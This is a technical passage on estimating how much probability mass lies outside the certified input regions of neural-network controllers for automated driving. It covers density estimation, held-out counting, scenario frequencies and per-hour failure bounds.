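Recordings from cars on the road are the most direct source of the input distribution, but they are rarely a random sample of driving. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses about 18 million events from Mercedes-Benz customers who agreed to share their data. A car sends a report only when its assistance systems detect a critical situation, so the events don't represent driving in general.

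A log that records only critical events leaves most of m, the probability mass outside the certified regions U, undetermined. Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers a recording, and 20% of the recorded inputs fall outside U. Those inputs contribute 0.0001 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ to m. The unrecorded 99.99% of inputs could contribute anything from 0 to 0.9999, and recording another 18 million critical events would not narrow that range.

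Fixed cameras avoid this problem because they record every vehicle that passes. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (de Gelder, Cator and colleagues, 2021) uses data from cameras at several US motorways. These recordings sample human-driven traffic at those places and times, and include no city streets. They show where vehicles were, not what a car's own radar or camera would have measured.

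A simulator samples from whatever distribution its programmers chose. Dong and colleagues collected training images for their underwater vehicle in a simulated pool larger than the tank where they tested the vehicle, because the extra space allowed more distance between objects. This made the images more varied, but how often each view appears depends on the pool's layout and the planned routes.

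Records from similar products are another starting point. Dong and colleagues suggest scaling them with expert knowledge and adding simulated data, and note that developers of conventional software do much the same. The records reflect the older product's customers, sensors and driving style.

Experts supply weights instead of samples. Suppose half of the engineer's recordings come from wet roads because her team wanted the network to learn both conditions equally well. An expert estimates that only 10% of driving is on wet roads. If 0.1% of the dry recordings and 2% of the wet ones fall outside U, the plain average is 1.05%, but the expert's weights give 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. Experts find it harder to judge how conditions combine. Christensen and colleagues observe that the range of a single parameter can be quite evident, but that the connections between parameters are almost impossible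 to define in advance if they depend on something as complex as weather. Those connections matter for Q too, since ignoring a correlation changed the mass of one braking box by a factor of 25.

Only data from the system's own operation are drawn from P itself. Dong and colleagues propose updating the estimate as these data arrive and using a detector for sudden changes. The braking engineer, however, will have these data only after the approval she is seeking.

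### How the controller changes its own inputs

Even a perfect random sample of human driving may not match the inputs the network will receive, because the network's decisions affect later ones. If it brakes late, it will see short gaps at high closing speeds more often than a cautious driver does.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 10 metres per second. A human driver starts to brake at a gap of 40 metres. The original braking network starts at about 23.3 metres, because its score becomes positive when the time to collision drops below 7/3 seconds. Each then slows steadily and stops two metres behind the queue. At a gap of 21.5 metres, the human is closing at 7.2 metres per second and the network at 9.6, so the two inputs lie in different boxes. If most people drive like this human, their logs give the network's box almost no weight, although the network passes through it on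 every such approach. If that box has no proof, estimating m from the logs gives a value that is too low.

The engineer needs recordings or simulations in which the network does the braking. Running the network in the background while a person drives isn't enough, because the person still controls the gap. In a simulation, the other vehicles also have to react realistically. If she later retrains the network to brake earlier, P changes, so she has to estimate m again even if every box still passes the verifier.

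She could estimate only how situations begin and let a simulation with the network in control produce the inputs that follow. The robot researchers did something similar when they weighted starting states. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because how a situation begins can also depend on who is driving. In a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in front, that car's sideways speed may have little to do with the driver behind it. The gap at the start does depend on the driver behind, and a driver who leaves long gaps may also invite more cut-ins.

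### Pixels, scenario parameters and learned features

For the braking network, the engineer can estimate a distribution over the two quantities that her certificates use. The camera network's certificates apply to images with thousands or millions of pixel values, far too many for a density estimate, so researchers estimate the density over a smaller set of scenario parameters or features learned from the images.

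Scenario parameters are quantities such as speeds and distances. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) notes that too few parameters oversimplify the scenario, and too many make the density hard to estimate. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues therefore start with a full description, such as a vehicle's speed at many moments, and apply a *singular value decomposition*, which expresses each speed profile as the average profile plus a weighted sum of standard patterns, ordered by how much variation each explains. They keep only the first few weights. In the 2021 study of US motorways, four weights replaced 51 speeds recorded over five seconds.

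A simulation can turn such parameters into gaps and closing speeds for the braking network. They aren't enough to determine the camera network's input, since a cut-in with the same speeds and distances can happen in sunshine or rain and involve a lorry or a motorcycle. The probability of the cut-in therefore doesn't determine the probability of any particular region of images.

The image experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues instead used features learned by a *variational autoencoder*. This has an encoder network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and a decoder network that turns such a list back into an image. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed colour images of 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 values each, to eight numbers for the density estimate. The balls around the decoded images allowed each pixel value to change by up to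 0.06.

The decoded images keep the objects' essential features but blur the background. If even one background pixel differs by more than 0.06 between a camera image and its decoded version, the camera image lies outside the ball, but the ball still gets that image's weight.

The error can be large, because many images compress to almost the same eight numbers. Suppose 1% of camera images compress to one small cell of the feature space, but only a tenth of those lie in the certified ball. The ball contains 0.1% of the inputs, but a calculation based on the feature density would give 1%. The engineer could instead attach the decoder to the front of the camera network and certify boxes of features, whose probabilities she can calculate. Those proofs would apply to the images the decoder produces, not to those the camera takes.

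### Kernel density estimation

Zhao and colleagues estimated their cell weights by placing a smooth bump on each recorded input. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives the general formula:

q(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) × [K((x − x₁)/h) + K((x − x₂)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)].

Here x₁ to xₙ are the recorded inputs, d is the number of quantities in each, and K is the shape of the bump, often a normal density. The *bandwidth* h sets the width of the bumps. The density q is high where many bumps overlap. Christensen and colleagues also put a bump on each record, but only to score whether a condition belongs to the ODD.

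The choice of bandwidth matters much more than the choice of K. If h is too small, the estimate has a spike at every recording. If it is too large, it smears out real features of the distribution. Chen measures the total error by squaring the difference between the estimated and true densities, integrating over all inputs, and taking the average over possible samples. For a smooth density and a large sample, this error is approximately

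A h⁴ + B / (n hᵈ),

where A depends on how sharply the true density curves and B on the shape of the bump. The term A h⁴ comes from smearing and B / (n hᵈ) from chance variation in the sample. Their sum is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), and substituting this value makes the error proportional to n^(−4/(d+4)). (Chen prints the exponent as −2/(d+4), which doesn't follow from his formulas. It is the rate for the error before squaring, as *A quantile-copula approach to conditional density estimation* (2007) gives it.)

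To halve the squared error, an engineer therefore needs 2^((d+4)/4) times as much data.

| Quantities per input | Data needed to halve the squared error | Data needed to reduce it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 8 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 16 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

Zhao and colleagues used eight features for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. With MNIST's 784 pixel values instead, halving the error would take 2¹⁹⁷ times as much data.

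The formula for the best bandwidth contains the unknown density, so the engineer chooses h from the data. One common method is *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which estimates the density at each recorded input using only the other recordings, then picks the h that makes the product of these estimates largest. If each input were included in its own estimate, the smallest h would always give the largest product, because each recording would sit at the peak of its own bump.

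A bandwidth that suits most of the data can still give unreliable values in the tails, where the outside mass often lies. Suppose U contains all closing speeds up to 30 metres per second, and the fastest of 10,000 recordings has a closing speed of 27, with the rest far lower. With normal bumps and a bandwidth of 1 metre per second, 0.13% of the fastest recording's bump lies above 30, so the estimated outside mass is 0.0013/10,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. With a bandwidth of 2, 6.7% of the bump lies above 30, and the estimate from the same recordings is 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 50 times higher.

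Bumps also extend past natural limits. With a bandwidth of 2 metres, 6.7% of the bump for a recorded gap of 3 metres lies below zero. Chen calls the resulting error *boundary bias* and notes that specially shaped bumps near the limit can reduce it.

### Normalising flows

A *normalising flow* learns a transformation instead of adding up bumps. It starts from a variable z with a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one, and uses a neural network f to stretch and bend it until x = f(z) resembles the data. The network has a special structure that makes f reversible, so the density of x is

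q(x) = (density of z at f⁻¹(x)) × |det(∂f⁻¹/∂x)|.

The last factor, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives, accounts for stretching. For example, suppose the gap is e^(3.5 + 0.5z) metres, which is always positive. At z = 0 the gap is 33.1 metres and grows by 16.6 metres per unit of z, so the density there is 0.399/16.6 ≈ 0.024 per metre. A real flow chains several transformations with many adjustable parameters, which are trained to give the recorded data a high density.

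de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, tested how much the choice of method matters for driving. They extracted 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Four numbers described each one: the speeds of the two vehicles, the sideways speed of the one cutting in, and the distance between them at the start. They fitted both kinds of density to different amounts of the data, from 10% to all of it, and repeated the experiment 50 times for each amount.

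On cut-ins left out of the fitting, the flow usually fitted better than kernel estimation, and clearly better with more than 30% of the data. Kernel estimation was slightly better with only 292 cut-ins. For the most extreme of the left-out cut-ins, kernel estimation fitted better with up to 40% of the data, and the two were about equal with more.

They then drew cut-ins from each density and simulated a driver model, an algorithm that brakes gently or hard depending on the risk of a rear-end collision. For each fitted density, they ran 10,000 ordinary simulations and 10,000 concentrated on critical cases. The estimated collision probability was about 40 times higher with kernel estimation than with flows, probably because kernel estimation puts more probability in the tails, where the collisions occur. Its estimate also fell with more data, which makes the bumps narrower. Nobody knows the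 true value, so the experiment can't show which estimate is closer.

The two methods used the same cut-ins, so the factor of 40 comes from how each one extrapolates beyond them. An event that appears in none of 2,916 independent cut-ins could still have a probability as high as about 10⁻³. Any much smaller estimate depends on the shape of the density, and a good fit to ordinary cut-ins is weak evidence that this shape is right in the tails.

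No single method was consistently best on a larger dataset either. Reichenbächer and colleagues compared three other methods on their 18 million critical events. The first, a *Gaussian mixture*, is a weighted sum of normal distributions. The second, a *Gaussian copula*, models each parameter separately and then describes how they depend on one another. The third, a Gaussian mixture copula, combines the two. It fitted better than the Gaussian copula in both scenarios they studied, but better than the Gaussian mixture in only one.

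### Counting instead of estimating a density

In the bound p ≤ m + (1 − m)e, only m describes inputs outside U, and the engineer can estimate it without a density. She takes a *held-out sample* of inputs from operation that nobody used to train the network or choose the certified regions, and checks whether each input falls in U. On the braking grid, she rounds the gap and closing speed down to the corner of their box and looks up whether that box has a proof. The share of inputs outside U is her estimate of m.

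If k of n independent inputs fall outside, the estimate is k/n, with a standard error of about √(m(1 − m)/n). The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula because each input is counted only as inside or outside. A density estimate needs much more data as the number of dimensions grows, because it has to be accurate at every point of the space.

If no sampled inputs fall outside U, the zero-failure bound applies. About 3,000 independent held-out inputs, all inside U, support the claim that m is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. m can still be bounded if some inputs fall outside U. With 10,000 inputs, the 95% upper limits on m are as follows.

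| Inputs outside U | Estimate of m | Upper limit on m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

These inputs don't need labels, because the check doesn't involve the correct output. A large sample therefore takes much less work to collect than it does for the inside error e. Supporting a claim that m is below 10⁻⁶ still takes three million independent inputs, and successive camera frames don't count as independent.

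Drawing artificial inputs from a fitted density does not replace collecting more recordings. If an engineer fits a density Q to 3,000 recordings, draws three million inputs from it and finds that all of them fall in U, she has good evidence about Q but has learned nothing more about P. In the example with the closing speeds, the two bandwidths gave outside masses of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. Counting the same 10,000 recordings, if they were held out, would show only that m is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, but this higher figure requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

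Counting also shows the mismatch between features and pixels. Suppose we estimate from a density over eight features that the certified balls hold 99% of the camera's inputs, but 2,990 of 3,000 new images fall outside every ball because they differ too much from each centre in at least one pixel. Then m is close to 1 and the bound is useless, however good the feature density is. This could easily happen with small balls around photographs, because two photographs of the same scene rarely match in every pixel.

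If the held-out inputs come from human driving, the count estimates the probability of an input falling outside the certified regions only under human driving.

### The same data cannot do both jobs

Suppose the engineer certifies a ball around each of 3,000 recorded images and then counts how many of those images fall outside U. The count is zero because every image is the centre of its own ball. The zero-failure formula would give m below 10⁻³, even though nearly all of the next 3,000 images might fall outside U. The formula is valid only for inputs that could have fallen outside U, which was impossible for these images. Choosing a bandwidth without leaving out the point under test is the same mistake.

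The mistake can also happen gradually. She might check a proper held-out sample, find five inputs outside U, run the verifier around those five, and count again. The new regions may be useful, but she built them to contain those five inputs, so the second count of zero is not evidence about future inputs, and she needs a fresh sample.

Training data cause a similar problem even when the regions lie on a fixed grid. A network usually separates the classes more clearly around its training inputs, so a verifier may succeed there more often than elsewhere. The share of training inputs inside U would then overstate the coverage. Recordings from the same drive are often near copies, so each drive should go entirely to training or entirely to the held-out sample.

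She can compare several versions of U on one held-out sample if she fixes them all before looking at it. With ten versions, she can allow each limit a 0.5% chance of being too low, so that all ten hold at once with 95% confidence. If no inputs in the sample fall outside the version she chooses, she then needs about 5,300 inputs, rather than about 3,000, to support m below 10⁻³.

Similarly, Christensen and colleagues build the ODD from one set of records and use another to set the score above which a condition counts as inside it. They base that threshold on a stated limit on how often the method may exclude a condition that belongs to the domain.

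### Where a density still helps

Counting works well for a few large regions. The engineer can count how many held-out inputs belong to queueing traffic, ordinary following and fast closing, and use the shares as weights for the separate inside errors. With 12,000 boxes and 3,000 inputs, however, at least three quarters of the boxes contain no input. Counting would give those boxes zero weight, so the cell-by-cell model needs a density, which assigns them some probability based on their neighbours.

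Testers can also use a density to generate tests. To draw a new scenario from a kernel density, a program picks a recorded scenario at random and adds a random offset drawn from the kernel. The 2021 method by de Gelder and colleagues can do this while holding some quantities fixed. For example, it can produce 50 different speed profiles that all begin at 15 metres per second with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

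The generated scenarios should resemble real ones and cover the same variety. De Gelder and colleagues (2022) check this with a measure based on the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly the average distance the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other. They note that comparing speeds and distances separately can miss a difference in how the two vary together.

Collisions are rare, so testers often draw dangerous scenarios more frequently than they occur and then correct the result. If a scenario is 100 times as likely in the tests as on the road, its result gets a weight of 1/100. The weight is the ratio of the road density to the test density, which counting can't provide for individual scenarios. The 2025 comparison used kernel estimation for the distribution of dangerous scenarios even when a flow described the traffic. Making that distribution's tails too wide only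 slows the calculation, but making them too narrow can leave out collisions and bias the result.

The same ratio lets the engineer carry evidence from one ODD to another. Suppose that of 10,000 held-out inputs, 9,000 involve slow closing, with one outside U, and 1,000 involve fast closing, with nine outside. The estimate of m is 0.001. If fast closing makes up 30% of inputs in the new ODD, the estimate becomes

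0.7 × 1/9,000 + 0.3 × 9/1,000 ≈ 0.0028.

If the inputs fall into two groups, she needs only each group's share in the new ODD. If the mix changes continuously with speed and gap, she needs the density of each input in both ODDs, and errors in either density carry over to the result. She also has to assume that inputs with the same speed and gap are equally likely to fall outside U in both ODDs. This is guaranteed for the braking network, whose only inputs are speed and gap, but not for a network that takes camera images. If the new ODD includes snow and the old one didn't, she has to record snowy images because there are none to reweight.

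## Scenario frequencies and rates per hour

The braking network's failure probability is per input, while accident statistics and safety targets are usually rates per hour or per kilometre. Engineers connect the two by dividing driving into scenarios, such as a cut-in or a vehicle ahead braking, and estimating how often each occurs.

### The bound as a sum over scenarios

Let λₛ be the *scenario frequency*, the average number of times per hour that scenario s occurs in the ODD. Let bₛ be an upper bound on the probability that the system fails during one occurrence. If every failure happens in a scenario on the list, then

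failures per hour ≤ λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ.

The bound still holds if scenarios overlap, because counting an event twice, as when a car cuts in and then brakes, can only raise the sum. But the bound can be too low if the list leaves out a scenario.

Each bₛ can have the same form as before, mₛ + (1 − mₛ)eₛ, with regions of scenario parameters in place of regions of network inputs. For a cut-in, a certified region is a set of starting gaps and speeds from which a verifier has proved the whole manoeuvre safe, as with the underwater vehicle's starting states. The outside mass mₛ is the probability that a cut-in starts outside the certified regions.

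The engineer therefore needs to know how often cut-ins occur and how their gaps and speeds are distributed when they do. A busier road might double the frequency without changing the distribution, and then she would only need to update λₛ.

BMW used both layers for its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For a brief event such as a cut-in, the method multiplies the event's hourly rate by the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, of a resulting collision and of an injury. Following a lorry can last many minutes, so the method multiplies the share of driving time spent following by the hourly rate of hazardous behaviour during that time, then by the collision and injury probabilities. If the car follows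 lorries 40% of the time and brakes wrongly once per 100,000 hours of following, this happens 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour of driving.

Werling and colleagues set the probability of hazardous behaviour to 1 for events that are rare enough, and accept the resulting risk if it is a small fraction of the total allowed. They don't allow this for long-lasting situations, which make up too much of the driving time. The engineer treats inputs outside U the same way as rare events.

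Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer if the same conditions affect both factors. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, multiply the rate of perception errors by the share of time in which an error would cause a collision. They treat the two as independent within each speed range. Suppose it rains 10% of the time. Errors occur once an hour in rain and 0.1 times an hour otherwise, and an error would cause a collision 50% of the time in rain and 10% of the time otherwise. Multiplying the overall averages gives 0.19 × 0.14 ≈ 0.027 collisions per hour. Calculating wet and dry driving separately gives 0.050 + 0.009 = 0.059, more than twice as many. Werling and colleagues recommend either conservative estimates or smaller scenarios in such cases.

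The terminology of the standards can hide this problem. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any equipment fault, uses *exposure* for being in a scenario where a hazard could cause harm, such as the camera network approaching a red light. It uses *occurrence* for meeting a condition that triggers the hazardous behaviour, which here might be low sun behind the light. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the standard never formally defines occurrence. An engineer who multiplies the two probabilities has to use the probability of low sun at red lights, which may differ from its probability during driving overall.

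### Setting a limit for each scenario

A regulator can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work out how often a scenario may end in a crash. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose this for MUSICC, a database of test scenarios for vehicle approval. If a scenario occurs λₛ times per hour and may cause at most R serious crashes per hour, then at most a fraction R/λₛ of its occurrences may end in a serious crash. Testers draw gaps, speeds and other parameters from their real-world distribution, simulate each case, and compare the fraction that end in a serious crash with R/λₛ.

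The proposal needs both layers and assumes that somebody else has calculated them. The database stores them with each scenario. If the stored frequency is half the true one, a system can pass with twice the acceptable crash rate, even if the simulations are perfect.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses the same division to decide how cautiously a car should drive. If a pedestrian appears on the road every 10 hours and the car may hit a pedestrian at most once every 10 million hours, the allowed probability of impact is 10⁻⁶ per encounter. Where pedestrians appear more often, the allowed probability is lower, and the car can meet it by reducing its maximum speed.

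MUSICC's limit applies to each scenario separately. With 200 scenarios and a limit of 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour for each, a car could pass every test and still crash at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Splitting cut-ins into those by cars and those by lorries would double the allowed rate for cut-ins without any change in the traffic. Myers and Saigol note that risk assessments in other fields commonly set limits for individual hazards. BMW's framework avoids the problem by comparing the total risk across all scenarios with the acceptable level.

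Dividing the driving into scenarios still leaves a very large number of tests to run. In Myers and Saigol's example, a severe outcome is acceptable in one test out of ten million, a figure they base on the rate of fatal crashes in the UK. Ten million tests without such an outcome wouldn't show that a system meets this limit, because a system exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of the same result. The zero-failure bound requires 30 million tests without a severe outcome.

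Two severe outcomes in ten million tests wouldn't show that the system exceeds the limit either. The probability of 0.18 given for this result is the probability of exactly two. A system at the limit would produce two or more with probability 0.26, and three or more with probability 0.08. At the usual 5% level, a test with zero to three severe outcomes therefore can't show whether the system is above or below the limit.

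### Counting scenarios in a log

To estimate scenario frequencies, an engineer needs a program that finds each scenario in recorded driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) uses one that attaches tags such as "changing lane", "decelerating" and "leading vehicle" to the surrounding vehicles, then searches for combinations of tags. For example, a cut-in occurs when a vehicle becomes the leading vehicle while changing lane.

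They applied it to 63 hours of driving and divided each count by 63. The intervals below assume that the counts follow a *Poisson distribution*, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. For k events in T hours, the 95% interval is roughly (k ± 1.96√k)/T.

| Scenario | Count in 63 hours | Rate per hour | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 19.5 to 21.8 |
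| Cut-in | 297 | 4.7 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.6 | 4.1 to 5.2 |

Cut-ins probably aren't independent, since heavy traffic produces many of them in a short time. An engineer can check by comparing the counts from separate drives of the same length. Under a Poisson distribution, the variance of the counts equals their mean. If it were four times the mean, the interval for cut-ins would be twice as wide, from 3.6 to 5.8 per hour. Even that interval would apply only to similar driving. All 63 hours came from one car whose 20 drivers repeated a prescribed route, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how much the rate varies between roads.

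The search program's count also contains errors. Suppose 95% of the cut-ins it reports are real, but it finds only 80% of those that happen. The corrected count is 297 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 353, or 5.6 per hour, which is above the whole Poisson interval. False detections only make the bound more conservative, but missed cut-ins can make it too low. Estimating how many the program misses requires watching a sample of complete recordings, because checking only the reported cut-ins can't reveal the missed ones. If the program tends to miss the sharpest cut-ins, the distribution of gaps and speeds will be wrong too.

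A 20% error in a common scenario's frequency changes its contribution to the bound by only 20%. Rare parameter values are a greater source of uncertainty. To decide which situations a manufacturer should foresee, De Gelder and Op den Camp multiply a scenario's frequency by the probability that its parameters fall outside a given range. This product is λₛmₛ if the engineer has proofs for exactly that range. De Gelder and Op den Camp looked for a range that the vehicle ahead would exceed only once in 100 hours. A kernel density gave an upper limit of 5.41 m/s² for that vehicle's average deceleration, but a method that models only the largest 10% of decelerations gave 3.36 m/s².

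Suppose the engineer had instead fixed her certified range in advance, and none of the 1,300 recorded braking events fell outside it. The zero-failure bound would put mₛ below 3/1,300, and multiplying by the frequency gives

(1,300/63) × (3/1,300) = 3/63 ≈ 0.048 per hour.

The number of braking events cancels out, so the limit depends only on the hours of recording. Showing that events outside the range occur less than once in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours of representative driving, however common the scenario is.

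She can study the system's behaviour within a scenario much faster, because she can stage the scenario. In an illustrative example by Werling and colleagues, testers re-enact a rare scenario 1,000 times on a test track, drawing the parameters from a distribution fitted to customer data. One sensor detects the other vehicle every time. Werling and colleagues estimate that sensor's failure probability as (failures + 1)/(tests + 2), which is about 0.001, although the paper prints 10⁻⁴. Similarly, they estimate a lane-keeping failure rate of 1/2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour from 2,000 hours without a failure.

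These estimates are posterior means under a uniform prior. They can be added across scenarios without splitting a confidence level, but they aren't 95% limits. In the lane-keeping example, the mean is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and the 95% limit is three times higher, at 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour. Under the same prior, there is a 37% probability that the true rate is above the mean.

Putze and colleagues object that scenario frequencies from human driving can't be independent of the automated system, for the same reason that a network that brakes late changes its own inputs. A manufacturer can partly correct for this after release. Under BMW's framework, the manufacturer monitors cars in operation, and it temporarily disables the system on certain stretches of road if the cars' behaviour or surroundings differ from the model.

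### Scenarios with no recorded examples

If cut-ins occur once an hour and each has a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴, they contribute at most 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The engineer has also listed a vehicle driving towards the car on the wrong side of a motorway, which never happened in 10,000 hours of recordings. By the zero-failure bound, its rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour with 95% confidence. If she has no evidence about how the system would respond and assumes that it always fails, this scenario adds about three times as much to the bound as cut-ins.

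The total is 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Oboril and colleagues calculate from German accident statistics that a human driver on a motorway has a severe or fatal accident about once in 130,000 hours, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the engineer's system failed as often as her bound allows, no more than about 2% of its failures could lead to such accidents for it to match the human rate.

Making cut-ins safer would lower the total by a quarter at most. Lowering the wrong-way driver's contribution to 10⁻⁵ by recording alone would take 300,000 hours. Proofs or simulations could lower it sooner. If they showed that the system fails in at most 1% of wrong-way encounters, the contribution would fall to 3 × 10⁻⁶, even if no such encounter had been recorded.

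She may have listed 50 such scenarios. If each had its own limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, the limits would add up to 0.015 per hour. If she grouped the scenarios before looking at the recordings and none of them occurred, the limit for the whole group would be 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

This doesn't work for scenarios that nobody listed. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can claim to find every hazard, and they combine systematic expert analysis with field data to reduce the chance of missing one. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on searching for dangerous scenarios and describes the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite. When a search finds a new dangerous scenario, the engineer can add it to her list, but she still has to estimate how often it occurs and how much remains undiscovered.

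She can't apply the zero-failure bound to "everything that wasn't in the log", because its count would always be zero, as it was for balls built around the recorded images. The *Good-Turing estimate* instead uses the types that appeared exactly once:

probability that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ (types seen once) / (events observed).

Researchers have used it for language, where new words and constructions keep appearing no matter how much text they collect. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* describes it in work on analysing sentences.

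Suppose the 10,000 hours contain 50,000 classified events, and 12 types of event occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next event is of a new type is 12/50,000 = 0.00024. At five events per hour, new types would appear 0.0012 times per hour, or 12/10,000. If the system failed at every such event, they would cause 1.2 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, twelve times the cut-in bound. This figure already includes the wrong-way driver and any other listed scenario that never appeared in the log.

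The number of scenario types seen exactly once in T hours can be used to estimate the total rate of types not yet seen. If a type occurs independently at a rate of r per hour, the probability of not seeing it in T hours is e^(−rT), and the probability of seeing it exactly once is rT e^(−rT). Its average contribution to the unseen rate is r e^(−rT), which is its probability of appearing once divided by T. Summing over all types gives the expected number seen once, divided by T. The engineer doesn't need to know how many types there are or how common each one is. She needs the number of unseen types only to divide the total rate among them, and the method then gives each an equal share.

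The estimate is correct on average but isn't an upper bound. If there is only one rare type, with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the engineer has a 37% chance of not seeing it in 10,000 hours. If she doesn't see it and every other type appears many times, she would estimate the unseen rate as zero when it is actually 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Applying the method to driving raises several further problems:

- **Recognising new types.** A tag search finds only the combinations that somebody has programmed. People would have to review events that match none of them, or new types would never enter the count.
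- **Deciding what counts as a type.** If a cut-in by a red lorry in light rain is its own type, many more types will appear only once. If every event is its own type, the estimated probability of a new one is 1. The engineer should fix the classification before counting.
- **Clustered events.** A carnival procession might produce 30 recorded events in one afternoon. It would look common, although the car met only one procession. Counting each type at most once per drive would reduce this error.

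### From frames to hours

If a bound applies to each camera frame, the conversion to hours is a multiplication. At 10 frames per second there are 36,000 frames in an hour, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per frame allows

36,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 3.6 × 10⁻³ failed frames per hour on average.

The earlier bound of about 10⁻³ per input would allow 36.

Each frame adds 10⁻⁷ to the expected number of failed frames, whether or not the frames are independent, because expected values always add. The number of separate failure episodes, however, depends on how many failed frames occur in a row.

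| Length of each episode | Failed frames per hour | Episodes per hour | Average time between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 278 hours |
| 5 frames (0.5 seconds) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,389 hours |
| 50 frames (5 seconds) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 13,889 hours |

Short episodes are more frequent but usually less dangerous. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, sudden glare hides the vehicle ahead for one frame, and the object-tracking software will very likely correct the error. If only episodes of at least five frames are dangerous, the engineer can divide the limit on failed frames by five to get a limit of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous episodes per hour, whatever the mixture of episode lengths.

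Oboril and colleagues tested a laser-scanner object detector on 25,200 frames, or 1.4 hours of recording. It had three safety-relevant misses, lasting 17 frames in total. That is 12.1 failed frames per hour (the paper prints "errors/second") and 2.1 misses per hour. They multiplied the failed frames per hour by the share of time in dangerous situations, which gave a collision about every 0.4 hours. Using misses per hour instead would give one about every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that treating every frame as a new situation doesn't distinguish one miss of 500 frames from 100 misses of five frames, and they planned to include duration in later work.

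Treating the frames as independent also makes the result look too precise. A Poisson interval based on the 17 failed frames runs from 7.1 to 19.4 per hour, so its upper end is less than three times its lower end. An interval based on the three misses runs from 0.4 to 6.3 per hour, and its upper end is 14 times its lower end. The data contain only three separate failures, and recording more frames of each would not have added another.

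If there are enough independent drives, the engineer can count the failed frames in each drive and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between drives. She doesn't need to model the correlation between frames, because this method allows any dependence within a drive.

This doesn't work if no frame fails, because there is no variation to measure. Suppose she records 10 hours, or 360,000 frames, without a failure. Treating the frames as independent would limit failures to 3/360,000 per frame, or 0.3 failed frames per hour. If episodes occur independently, the recording instead supports a limit of 3/10 = 0.3 episodes per hour, and a camera with ten times as many frames per second would give the same limit. To convert this to failed frames, she would have to multiply by the average episode length. An average of 50 frames would give a limit of 15 failed frames per hour, but she can't estimate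 that average from a recording without failures.

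## What certificates add to random testing

The engineer estimates the outside mass m by counting how many operational inputs fall outside the certified regions U. She could instead label the same inputs and run an ordinary random test on them, with no verifier. If 3,000 independent inputs all fall in U, m is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. If the network makes no mistakes on the same 3,000 inputs, the failure probability p is below 10⁻³ with the same confidence, and she doesn't need to know the inside error e.

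If the engineer only applies her 12,000 proofs to the same labelled sample, they can never give a better bound on p than the random test. The certificate bound counts every input that falls outside U or that the network gets wrong inside U. The random test counts only mistakes, all of which the certificate bound also counts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs fall outside U and the network is right on all 10,000. The random test limits p to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, while the upper limit on m alone is 1.7 × 10⁻³.

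### Labels and unsampled inputs

Counting how many inputs fall in U takes no labels, but this often saves less time than the 800-plus hours needed to label 300,000 inputs at ten seconds each. A property precise enough to prove is generally also precise enough to test automatically. For example, the correct braking decision follows from the gap and closing speed, so a program can check 300,000 outputs almost instantly. For the camera network, labels take a long time to produce, but establishing e requires labels too.

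The saving matters when each test is a physical run. For the underwater vehicle that learned to dock, a computer can quickly check whether a starting state lies in a certified cell, but testing from that state means putting the vehicle in the water.

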